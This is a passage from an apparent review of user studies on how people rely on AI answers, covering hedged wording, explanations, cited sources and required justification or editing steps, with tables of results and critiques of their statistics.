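Chatbots express doubt in words more often than in numbers. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the internet. Most also saw answers from an AI search engine, half of which were wrong. For two of the groups, the researchers added doubt to half of the answers, using phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" for one group and "It's not clear, but it seems" for the other.

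| Group | People | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 114 | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without doubt | 104 | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with "I'm not sure" | 92 | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with "It's not clear" | 94 | 77.6% | 67.9% |

People agreed with the AI significantly less often, and were more accurate, when its answers included "I'm not sure" than when they expressed no doubt. The effects of "It's not clear" were smaller and not significant. People who never saw the AI's answers did best.

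The researchers assigned the doubt at random, so it didn't indicate which answers were wrong. It seems to have made people more careful in general. When a wrong AI answer included no doubt, people in the "I'm not sure" group still answered correctly about 44% of the time, compared with 33% in the group that never saw doubt. When a wrong answer did include doubt, they answered correctly 52% of the time. They also reported searching the internet themselves more often for answers with doubt (34% of cases) than for answers without it (23%).

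General caution helped because half of the answers were wrong. Within the "I'm not sure" group, doubt lowered accuracy by 3.0 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 when the AI was wrong. If these effects stayed the same, doubt added at random would help only if more than about 26% of answers were wrong. With 10% wrong, it would reduce accuracy by nearly two points. These estimates are rough, but they show why a warning that helped in this experiment could lower accuracy beside a more accurate system. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a similar earlier result, in which hedging made people accept fewer answers without making them more accurate.

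Medical questions also have answers that people can look up, but someone who reads "I'm not sure" beside a Czech translation may have nothing to check it against. She can ask for a back-translation or rephrase her English, but the warning doesn't show which part of the translation is in doubt.

Words also leave more room for interpretation than numbers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on 4% of answers that opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% with "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". Users apparently respond differently to "pretty sure" and "pretty confident", which a designer might treat as equivalent. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences could be due to chance.

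### Long answers and misplaced confidence

A chatbot's usual answers give little indication of how likely they are to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared people's confidence in AI answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The 301 participants read the answers with explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct.

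People who read the models' ordinary explanations generally overestimated the accuracy of the answers. They also had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would have rated the right answer higher about 59% or 60% of the time, depending on the model, while the models' own probabilities would have been higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. The probabilities therefore contained information about errors that the explanations didn't convey to readers.

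People may have overestimated the models' accuracy partly because of how the questions were chosen. Steyvers and colleagues selected them to cover the models' whole range of confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone who knew from experience that chatbots usually answer such questions correctly would have expected a higher score. The choice of questions wouldn't explain why people found it hard to tell right answers from wrong ones.

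In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations, depending on the model, and 24 to 34 for short ones. People were more confident after reading the long ones, but no better at recognising right answers. A student choosing between rewrites might likewise trust one more because its explanation is longer.

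Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's probability, such as "not sure" with a low probability. There, people's confidence was closer to the model's accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This analysis simulates a system whose wording always matches, which no participant used. It may underestimate the benefit, because people could learn to pay attention to wording that had proved reliable.

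Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and matching the wording did not improve those answers. As in the income experiment, judging the AI better helped little without a better alternative, and these participants lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted. When they departed from the AI's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right in 39% of those cases.

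### Explaining why a model is unsure

A tool could also explain why its answer is uncertain. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people each judged an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. They all saw each verdict (true or false) with a certainty percentage, and could open the two documents behind the verdict. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three groups, which read reasons for the system's certainty or uncertainty, reasons for its verdict, or only a restatement of the verdict and percentage. For each claim, participants had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

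| Explanation | Used correct verdicts | Used incorrect verdicts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for certainty or uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points |

The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the verdicts or how well they separated correct verdicts from incorrect ones. Across all groups, people used 62.6% of verdicts with a certainty above 50% and 46.5% of those below. But everyone saw the percentage, so the experiment can't show whether seeing it improved decisions.

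The percentage was also easy to misread. The researchers derived it from the entropy of the model's probabilities for "true" and "false", which measures how undecided the model was. Participants may well have taken it for the probability that the verdict was right. In one example, the system judged a claim about windmills to be false with 31% certainty. If that were the probability that the verdict was right, the claim would be more likely to be true, and the system should have given the opposite verdict.

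*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) introduced the method used to produce the reasons for uncertainty. The method finds passages in the claim and the documents that agree or conflict, and a model then describes how they affect its certainty. The windmill explanation listed two agreements and one conflict between the claim and a document, and described how each raised or lowered the certainty. Some participants found such explanations hard to follow, and one called them "very contradictory and confused".

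People said they had used the documents in 67.8% of decisions and the confidence percentage in 31%. Of those who saw no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. The explanations seem to have replaced some of this reading without making decisions noticeably better or worse.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that includes this experiment, Sun (2026) distinguishes three qualities of an explanation: whether it makes sense to people, whether it reflects how the model reached its answer, and whether it helps users achieve their goal. In the earlier work on the method, people rated explanations on points such as helpfulness and consistency, but high ratings on those points don't show that an explanation will help anyone decide.

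For a translation, the documents would be in a language the user can't read, so reasons for uncertainty might matter more. The most useful reasons would probably be ones that she can check in her own language. For example, a tool could point out that "hold your kidney medicine" might mean either to stop taking it or to keep taking it, and that the Chinese translation uses the second meaning. A physician who meant the first could then change "hold" to "stop taking". If the model had not detected the ambiguity, she would get no warning, and the model might also report high confidence.

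## Written explanations for answers the reader cannot check

Chatbots more often explain why an answer is right than why it might be wrong. Someone who can't judge the answer may hope that the explanation will reveal a mistake, but it could also make wrong answers as convincing as right ones. In the Spanish translation experiment, people who read explanations corrected about half of their wrong decisions and abandoned about a fifth of their right ones. Most experiments on this question use facts, exam problems or puzzles because researchers know the right answers to them.

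In these experiments, an explanation is text that supports an answer. It doesn't have to describe how the model reached the answer, though readers often assume it does. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Nine thought at least some of its explanations were fairly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers.

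### Why checking has to be easier than solving

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the person verify the answer. In one example, an AI system reports that there is a way through a maze, and a person has to decide whether that is true. With nothing else to go on, she must solve the maze herself or take the answer on trust. If the system also draws the path, she can follow it in a few seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. Checking a path is quicker than finding one, so she can accept good answers with little effort and spend more on the rest.

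Even in a maze, this check can confirm the answer but not refute it. If the path crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, but there may still be another way through.

Fok and Weld then change the task to finding which of three exits is closest. A path to one exit no longer helps much, since the other two may be closer. They predict that people would do well if the system drew the shortest path to each exit. A person could then compare the lengths, though she would still have to trust that each path was the shortest to its exit. A writer choosing among four rewrites has a similar problem, because praise for one doesn't show that the others are worse.

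Many explanations do not let the reader check the answer. Suppose a system labels a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The praise is a credible reason for the label, but it does not show the reader that the review ends by calling the film terrible. By contrast, if a system gives Ulm as Einstein's birthplace and highlights a sentence with that fact in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer.

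Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanations let people verify the AI system's answers. In all five tasks where the explanations did, people and the system together outperformed either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the system's answers and confidence scores. The difference is large, but Fok and Weld knew the results when they sorted the tasks, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction made before an experiment would be. They also acknowledge that verification is a matter of degree.

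The reader also needs enough knowledge to recognise a good explanation. Anyone can check a path through a maze by following it, but someone who knows no Chinese cannot tell whether a grammatical argument about a Chinese sentence is correct.

Fok and Weld think a person who can't verify an answer should go with whichever is more likely to be right, her own judgment or the system's. Someone who is right 60% of the time should therefore accept the answer of a system that is almost never wrong. Fok and Weld would call this appropriate even if the answer turned out to be wrong. In the translation experiments, the same decision would then count as over-reliance, because decisions are judged by whether the answer was correct.

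### Explanations and sources for trivia questions

In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues asked 308 US adults eight trivia questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Participants saw an AI system's answer to each question, which was wrong half the time. The answer came alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both.

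| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without explanations or sources, people agreed more with the wrong answers, probably because the choice of questions made those answers sound more plausible. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the two. Sources were a better signal of correctness, since they increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

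An explanation that makes people agree with an AI more often can still raise their accuracy if the AI is usually right. Adding an explanation to the sources improved accuracy by 6.5 percentage points when the AI was right and reduced it by 8.7 when the AI was wrong. If these effects stayed the same at other error rates, explanations would raise overall accuracy whenever fewer than about 43% of the AI's answers were wrong. A company testing a system that is right 90% of the time would therefore find that explanations make users more accurate overall, even though users would catch fewer of the system's errors.

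Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw the links but didn't open any. This difference may be because the people who opened sources were more careful. They still answered wrongly most of the time, even though the links were real and generally accurate.

Some participants found an answer more credible just because it came with links. Links to irrelevant or invented pages could therefore make a wrong answer more convincing.

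Evidence also has to be quick to use. Martin-Boyle and colleagues report that PaperTrail's extra information cluttered the screen and made the tool harder to use, which may help explain why researchers' lower trust didn't lead them to edit more.

An explanation sometimes contains evidence that the answer is wrong. One wrong answer in the trivia experiment was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People still agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it didn't. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations had contradictions, and the researchers hadn't planted them, so those three questions may have differed in other ways.

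Explanations also increased agreement with AI predictions without improving accuracy in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026). The experiment's 320 participants predicted people's incomes or whether pupils would pass a course, with the help of GPT-4o's predictions. Some also saw explanations written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the predictions significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none. In an exploratory analysis, agreement with wrong predictions rose at least as much as agreement with right ones.

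No explanation could have let participants verify the predictions of whether a pupil would pass, because age, study time and family background don't determine the result. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar lack of benefit from explanations of energy forecasts, but its judges were language models, so the finding is weak evidence about human readers.

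### Exam problems that readers could not solve

Palod and colleagues tested explanations on people who mostly couldn't work out the answer themselves. They gave 125 high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Each person judged eight answers by the language model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

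The researchers randomly divided participants into five groups of 25. The first group saw only the answers. The second also saw the reasoning trace, the text the model generates before it answers, and the third saw a summary of the trace instead. The fourth saw an argument that the answer was right, and the fifth saw arguments for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
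|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided arguments and reasoning traces persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments both for and against an answer make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People accepted more wrong answers with one-sided arguments than with anything else. Among participants who said they couldn't solve the problem, those who read a one-sided argument judged 51.2% of answers correctly, barely better than chance.

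The case against reasoning traces is much weaker. People who read them accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw only the answer, but accepted many more right ones. The ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by d′, was 0.57 with traces, 0.54 with arguments for and against, and 0.16 with the answer alone. Traces and two-sided arguments therefore seem to have been about equally informative, and the main difference is that two-sided arguments made people less willing to accept answers. Participants who couldn't solve the problem did slightly better with traces (58.9% correct, compared with 56.7%).

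The paper also measures "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 47.3% for people who saw only the answer and lower for every group given an explanation, between 40.9% and 43.9%. But each percentage in the table is based on only about 100 judgments, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance.

A designer who relied on participants' ratings would have chosen the wrong explanation. In 83.0% of cases, participants found the one-sided arguments helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the traces. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote those arguments after R1 had answered.

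### More confident, but hardly more accurate

An AI's explanation can raise people's confidence much more than their accuracy. In an experiment reported in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted how it would answer a related one. They then read GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and predicted again. Their mean confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

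Because participants predicted the model's answers rather than judging whether they were right, the experiment doesn't show whether explanations help people spot errors. Seeing each question twice may also account for some of the added confidence. Hong and Roth describe cases in which a plausible detail misled someone whose first prediction had been correct. One participant took a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

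*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured whether explanations help people judge answers. Nineteen undergraduates judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's working. The students had passed a mathematics test to take part and could evidently judge most answers without help, so the explanations had little room to improve their accuracy.

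Zhu and colleagues also propose a score that doesn't reward people for agreeing with a system that is usually right. It sorts answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a judge who sees only the answer gets it right. The score is the average accuracy across the four groups when judges also see the explanation:

Score = ¼ × (right and judged correctly + right and misjudged + wrong and judged correctly + wrong and misjudged)

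The score is the average of four terms, each the share of one group that judges get right with the explanation. A reader who accepts every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time has 90% accuracy, but her score is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4, or 0.5, the same as guessing.

When Zhu and colleagues applied this score to seven models, the more accurate models tended to do worse, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to detect. Adding outside information, such as a fact-check or a comparison with the model's other attempts at the same problem, helped, but rewording the explanations or adding expressions of confidence didn't. The judges in these tests were language models, which agreed only moderately with the students, so it is uncertain whether people would benefit in the same way.

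### Explanations that worked on a law-school test

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 science and engineering students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Every student saw ChatGPT-5's answers, six right and four wrong. They randomly assigned each student to see only these answers, or also to see ChatGPT-5's explanations, human experts' explanations, or ChatGPT-5's stated probability for each option.

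| Shown with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Chose the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanations | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert explanations | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations raised students' accuracy by 24 points over seeing the answer alone, with 16 points coming from accepting more right answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones. Only the students who saw explanations did better than the 60% they could have scored by accepting every answer. The probabilities helped little, partly because ChatGPT-5 often gave very high ones to its wrong answers.

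The gain in overall accuracy is large, but the evidence that the explanations helped students catch errors is weaker. It comes from only four questions, which gave 80 decisions in each group of 20 students. Students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations got 38 of the 80 right, compared with 22 for those who saw only the answer. The paper reports identical statistical results for this comparison and for overall accuracy, which looks like a copying mistake, so it is unclear whether the improvement in catching errors was statistically significant on its own.

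The explanations may have worked because students could check them. Everything needed to answer the question was on the screen, so a student could compare an explanation with the wording of the argument. The researchers had also asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences on each of the four options, so a student who doubted its choice could read about the other three. This is close to Fok and Weld's idea of showing the path to every exit.

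Another, simpler possibility is that some participants benefited mainly from having difficult sentences put more plainly. Participants needed good English to take part, but nobody tested it.

### Why visual puzzles gave a different result

Cohen and colleagues also used puzzles in which people choose the missing panel in a grid of shapes from eight options. In an experiment with 100 students, those who worked alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles, while those who saw an AI system's answers solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding explanations, probabilities or heatmaps of the parts of the picture that influenced the system made no significant difference compared with showing the answer alone.

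Students who read explanations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with 84.2% of its right answers, but found the right answer only 16.2% of the time when the model was wrong. When students saw probabilities, these figures were 75.8% and 37.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the one for wrong answers was close.

In a smaller experiment, 27 students first saw the AI's answer and then an explanation or a heatmap. The answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Accuracy was 48.8% after they saw the explanation or heatmap, which raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

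Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit the law questions better because those questions are also in words. Students had to turn a verbal rule back into shapes to use an explanation of a puzzle. The experiments also used different AI models, and the probabilities for the puzzles were often spread over several options, which may have made those probabilities more useful as a warning.

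The instructions to the models differed too. For the puzzles, the researchers asked Claude to explain only the option it thought best. A student might confirm the explanation's claim that the number of circles rises by one in each row, but not notice that the chosen panel breaks a rule about colour. An explanation of all eight options might have revealed this. Researchers could test this directly by giving one group an explanation of the chosen option and another group an explanation of every option, with the same model and questions.

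### What a learner can check about a rewrite

ParaScope's explanations mostly described tone, which is hard for a learner to verify. The table shows how the Korean student might check three possible explanations of the sentence she chose, "I would appreciate your assistance and opinion."

| Explanation | How she could check it |
|---|---|
| "This version is more polite." | She would need the feel for English tone that she lacks. |
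| "This version replaces 'feedback' with 'opinion'." | She can compare the two sentences and look up both words. |
| "Students use this phrase in emails to professors", with a link to an example | She can open the link and see who wrote to whom, and about what. |

Questions about politeness also have no single correct answer, so even a perfect explanation couldn't prove that one version is more polite the way a path proves that a maze can be solved.

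A cited example is easier to check, but it shows only that a wording is acceptable in that setting. If a university's writing guide recommends "I would appreciate your feedback" for emails to professors, the student still doesn't know whether the phrase is better than her own sentence. The tool should take its examples from real pages, because a language model can invent a convincing quotation. Most people in the trivia experiment never opened a link, so it would help to show the example itself beside the rewrite, with a note of who wrote it and to whom.

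An explanation could also include a reason against each rewrite. For the student's sentence, the explanation might be that the new wording is more formal, but "opinion" may not get her the detailed comments she wants. She may have to take the remark about formality on trust, but she can judge the one about "opinion" herself because she knows what kind of reply she wants.

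## Asking users to justify, label or edit before they accept

Explanations and examples help only people who read them, so some designers require users to do something before they can accept an AI output, such as deciding for themselves first or writing down a reason. Researchers call this cognitive forcing because the step interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think about the case. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" are meant to stop doctors from settling on a diagnosis too early.

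### Three ways to slow people down

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried this with AI advice about food. Their 199 online participants were shown pictures of meals and asked to choose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both the ingredient and the replacement. In a quarter of the questions, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and recommended replacing something else.

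Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others first had to do one of three things:

- click a button to see the suggestion
- make their own choice, which they could then change
- wait 30 seconds

| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Explanation at once | Forcing step first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
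| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The steps reduced over-reliance, and the three did not differ significantly. But people who used them still did much worse than people without AI on cases the AI got wrong, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once, and 67% of the time with one of the steps. If the effects stayed the same at other error rates, the steps would raise accuracy only when more than about a fifth of the suggestions were wrong.

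The physicians and the people who judged Spanish translations also had to decide before they saw any signal. If committing to an answer first makes people more careful, those experiments may underestimate how much people over-rely on a signal that a tool shows immediately.

Participants rated the task about equally difficult with and without a forcing step. Their ratings don't support the alternative explanation suggested in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), that forcing steps worked because they made the task harder.

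### Who benefited, and who minded

Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. They conclude that the steps mostly helped people who scored high on it, but the evidence is mixed. When the AI was wrong, the share who chose the right ingredient rose from 8% to 29% in the high-scoring half and nearly as much, from 9% to 26%, in the other half. The share who also chose the best replacement rose from 2% to 11% in the high-scoring half and from 3% to 6% in the other half, where the change was not significant. The researchers tested each half separately and did not report a test of the difference between them.

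When asked whether they would like to use the system frequently, participants gave it 3.62 out of 5 with a forcing step and 3.78 without, which was not a significant difference. They did find the system more complex with the step, and people who enjoyed thinking hard liked the steps less. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, slightly overstates these results when it reports that participants disliked the steps. It also quotes an expert who expects doctors and lawyers to tolerate such friction, but users of consumer apps to abandon it.

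Later experiments have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person experiment in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people low in need for cognition. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models in decisions, says forcing may even increase uncritical acceptance in some settings, and mentions physicians who tire of alerts.

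The wording of a required question can matter too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI drafts, such as a news summary, along with the plan behind each draft. Three of the five plans contained a planted error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed. A third did both, and a fourth did neither.

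People asked to look for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and people asked to imagine a failed step accepted the most. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively, but neither group differed significantly from the people who answered no question. Participants still found the question about a failed step more helpful.

### Writing a reason for each suggestion

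The most encouraging result comes from a writing task. Tao and colleagues, who cite the surveys of uncritical acceptance among students, ran an experiment in a data science course at an American university. Students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for using educational data to settle a question about teaching. GPT-4.1 then gave each of them eight suggestions tailored to the draft. The researchers had instructed it to make four suggestions sound and four flawed, each with a different kind of flaw:

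| Flaw | What the suggestion recommended | Most common reason for rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Citing an invented or misapplied theory, with fictitious references | It contradicts or doesn't fit the argument (24 students) |
| Decontextualization | Adding an irrelevant data source | It is outside the topic or scope (20) |
| Invalid inference | Interpreting possible results illogically | The logic is wrong (22) |
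| Genre mismatch | Putting the main hypothesis after a long background section | The change is unnecessary (12) |

One of the researchers checked 152 of the suggestions, and every flawed one had the intended flaw. Students saw all eight suggestions at once, with a note that AI content can include mistakes. The researchers randomly assigned 65 students to accept or reject each suggestion, and another 64 to also write a short reason for each decision.

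| | Decision only | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Gap | 16 points | 45 points |
| Accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

Students who wrote reasons accepted fewer flawed suggestions without becoming more reluctant to accept sound ones. Their d′, which measures how well people tell good suggestions from bad, was about 1.3, compared with 0.5 for the other group. The improvement was slightly larger than the one the question table produced for Spanish translations, though the tasks were very different.

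Half of the suggestions were flawed, which Tao and colleagues acknowledge is far more than a current model would normally produce. Writing reasons would improve decisions at any error rate if it had no effect on how often people accepted sound suggestions, but the margin of error includes a fall of about five percentage points. With a fall that large, writing reasons would improve decisions overall only when more than about one suggestion in six was flawed.

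### More clicks or more thought?

A third group of 62 students used an interface like those of commercial chatbots. They could accept all the suggestions, reject them all or accept some. Because of a configuration error, students who chose "some" could then select only one suggestion. The error didn't affect the initial choice between all, none and some, so the researchers could still compare how many students accepted everything, but not which suggestions the others wanted.

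In this group, 32% accepted everything, compared with 31% of the students who had to decide on each suggestion separately. Extra clicks alone therefore seem to have made little difference to how many students accepted everything. Tao and colleagues conclude that the benefit came from having to put a reason into words.

The experiment doesn't establish this, because writing reasons also took longer. Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time was 297 seconds with reasons and 121 without. Asking for reasons may also make students suspect that some suggestions are bad. Tao and colleagues answer that such suspicion would have made students reject more sound suggestions too. But it could also make students read more carefully, and careful readers would still accept the sound ones. The researchers propose a better test, in which another group would spend the same time writing something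 that doesn't evaluate the suggestions.

Students often gave shallow reasons. They accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding" or "extra evidence always nice", and some repeated the statement in the suggestion that a change would improve the flow. Some wrote "Not really necessary" about every flawed suggestion.

Even students who rejected the invented theory seldom noticed that it was invented; only 14 mentioned a factual error. Of the 24 who said it contradicted or didn't fit their argument, 18 gave no other reason. One asked, "why would I propose evidence that goes against that?" This student was right to reject the theory, but the same reasoning would lead them to reject a real study that a good proposal should discuss.

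The step therefore probably did not work mainly by making students check facts. They may have read the suggestions more slowly and compared them with what they wanted to argue, which they could do without knowing the research literature. However, nearly half had used AI to help draft the proposal and may have known their own argument less well than the researchers assumed.

Tao and colleagues did not assess whether the revised proposals were better. The activity was ungraded, so students had little incentive to write careful reasons. They might try harder if their reasons were graded, or they might ask a chatbot to write them.

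### Labelling or editing a translation

Users who have to write a reason must still accept or reject the text. Other interfaces let them attach a judgment to it or edit it. In *Sustaining Human Agency, Attending to Its Cost*, Xiao, Hancock and colleagues (2025) compared these options in conversations between 45 recent Chinese immigrants to the United States and 45 native English speakers.

Each pair had 30 minutes to discuss, by text message, where a fictional immigrant family should live. The immigrant knew the family's needs, and the native speaker knew about two houses. The immigrants rated their own English as medium. They wrote in Mandarin, and a translation system put each message into English. What they could do next depended on their group:

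- Labelling: They could mark the English with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which their partner saw.
- Editing: They could change the English before sending it.
- Editing with hints: They could also see two paraphrases of the English by a language model.

| | Labelling | Editing | Editing with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants' sense of control (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 5.95 | 6.13 |
| Partners' rating of the immigrants' control (1 to 7) | 5.30 | 5.73 | 5.87 |
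| Topics raised per pair | 6.20 | 7.93 | 9.00 |
| Immigrants' average number of follow-up messages | 3.76 | 2.89 | 2.50 |
| Agreement on the family's priorities (0 to 1) | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Immigrants who could edit felt much more in control of what their messages conveyed. Their partners noticed no significant difference. Pairs in the editing groups covered more topics, but the immigrants followed up on them less. The paper's averages for whole pairs show more follow-up messages in the editing groups, but this is probably a mistake because it contradicts both the paper's text and its figures for individuals.

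The last row of the table is the most worrying for designers. After the conversation, both people in each pair ranked five considerations, such as cost and schools, by importance to the family. Pairs in the editing groups agreed much less on the ranking, so the immigrants' greater sense of control came with poorer shared understanding.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that editing English took attention away from the conversation. This is plausible, but participants in all three groups reported about the same workload. Immigrants who couldn't correct a bad translation may also have sent another message to explain what they meant. That would count as a follow-up, and it might have told the partner more than a corrected sentence would. The editing groups also spread the same 30 minutes over more topics.

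The researchers did not rate the quality of the English messages, so it is unknown whether the edits improved them. They also did not compare the thumbs ratings with an independent judgment of the translations. A thumbs-up on a wrong translation could make the partner trust it more. No group had to send the translation as it was, so the experiment can't show whether any of the three options was better than none.

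Immigrants felt in control, although they took most of their corrections from the paraphrases, which came from another AI system and which they also had to judge. They looked at the paraphrases for about 30% of their messages and used words from them in about 20%. In the messages they edited, 63% of the changed words came from the paraphrases.

### When the user lacks the knowledge

A required step can make people use what they know, but it doesn't teach them anything. Suppose two writers each look closely at 40% of an AI's flawed suggestions, and a required step raises this to 90%. The first recognises 60% of the flaws she looks at, so she catches 54% of all flawed suggestions instead of 24%. The second recognises only 10%, so she catches 9% instead of 4%. Both improve, but the gap between them grows from 20 to 45 percentage points. Tao and colleagues also worry about this, but they couldn't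 test it because students took part anonymously and nobody had measured their knowledge beforehand.

Their result may not carry over to non-native writers, because the flaws concerned theory, data, logic and structure, not language. The writer who used "ratio" where English needs "proportion" could only have justified it by writing that it sounded right. Requiring a reason could also make such a writer reject good English, because she may find it easier to explain why she refused an unfamiliar idiom than why she accepted it.

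Asking writers for reasons seems more likely to help them catch changes in meaning than errors of tone or idiom. If the Korean student had to say why "opinion" was a good replacement for "feedback", she might realise that she wanted detailed comments. An experiment could test this by planting both kinds of flaw in rewrites and asking half of the writers for reasons. If the students in the data science course did well because they compared each suggestion with their own argument, the writers who give reasons should catch more changes in meaning than the others, but few more errors of tone or idiom.

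*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* provides some evidence about a required step in a language task. Its 210 participants used AI suggestions to correct spelling and grammar in short texts. Some saw only part of an explanation and had to work out the rest, which reduced their over-reliance on incorrect suggestions. But correcting grammar this way requires some knowledge of the language.

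*An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) cites studies in which people who knew only one language managed to interpret and revise machine translations when they had background knowledge or several translation options. This ability is more useful to someone reading a translation into her own language than to someone sending a translation she can't read. The hotel guest who knows no Czech can't edit the Czech, and a thumbs-up from her would be no evidence that it is right. The tool could instead require her to answer a question about the back-translation, such as which arrival date it gives, before she sends the message. This would make her read the back-translation, but it wouldn't reveal an error in the Czech that the back-translation had corrected.

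Required steps also take time. In the data science course, writing reasons added about 22 seconds per suggestion. ParaScope's users asked for rewrites about 12 times each in some 20 minutes. At that rate, writing a reason for each request would have added more than four minutes to an email, and some users already felt overloaded.

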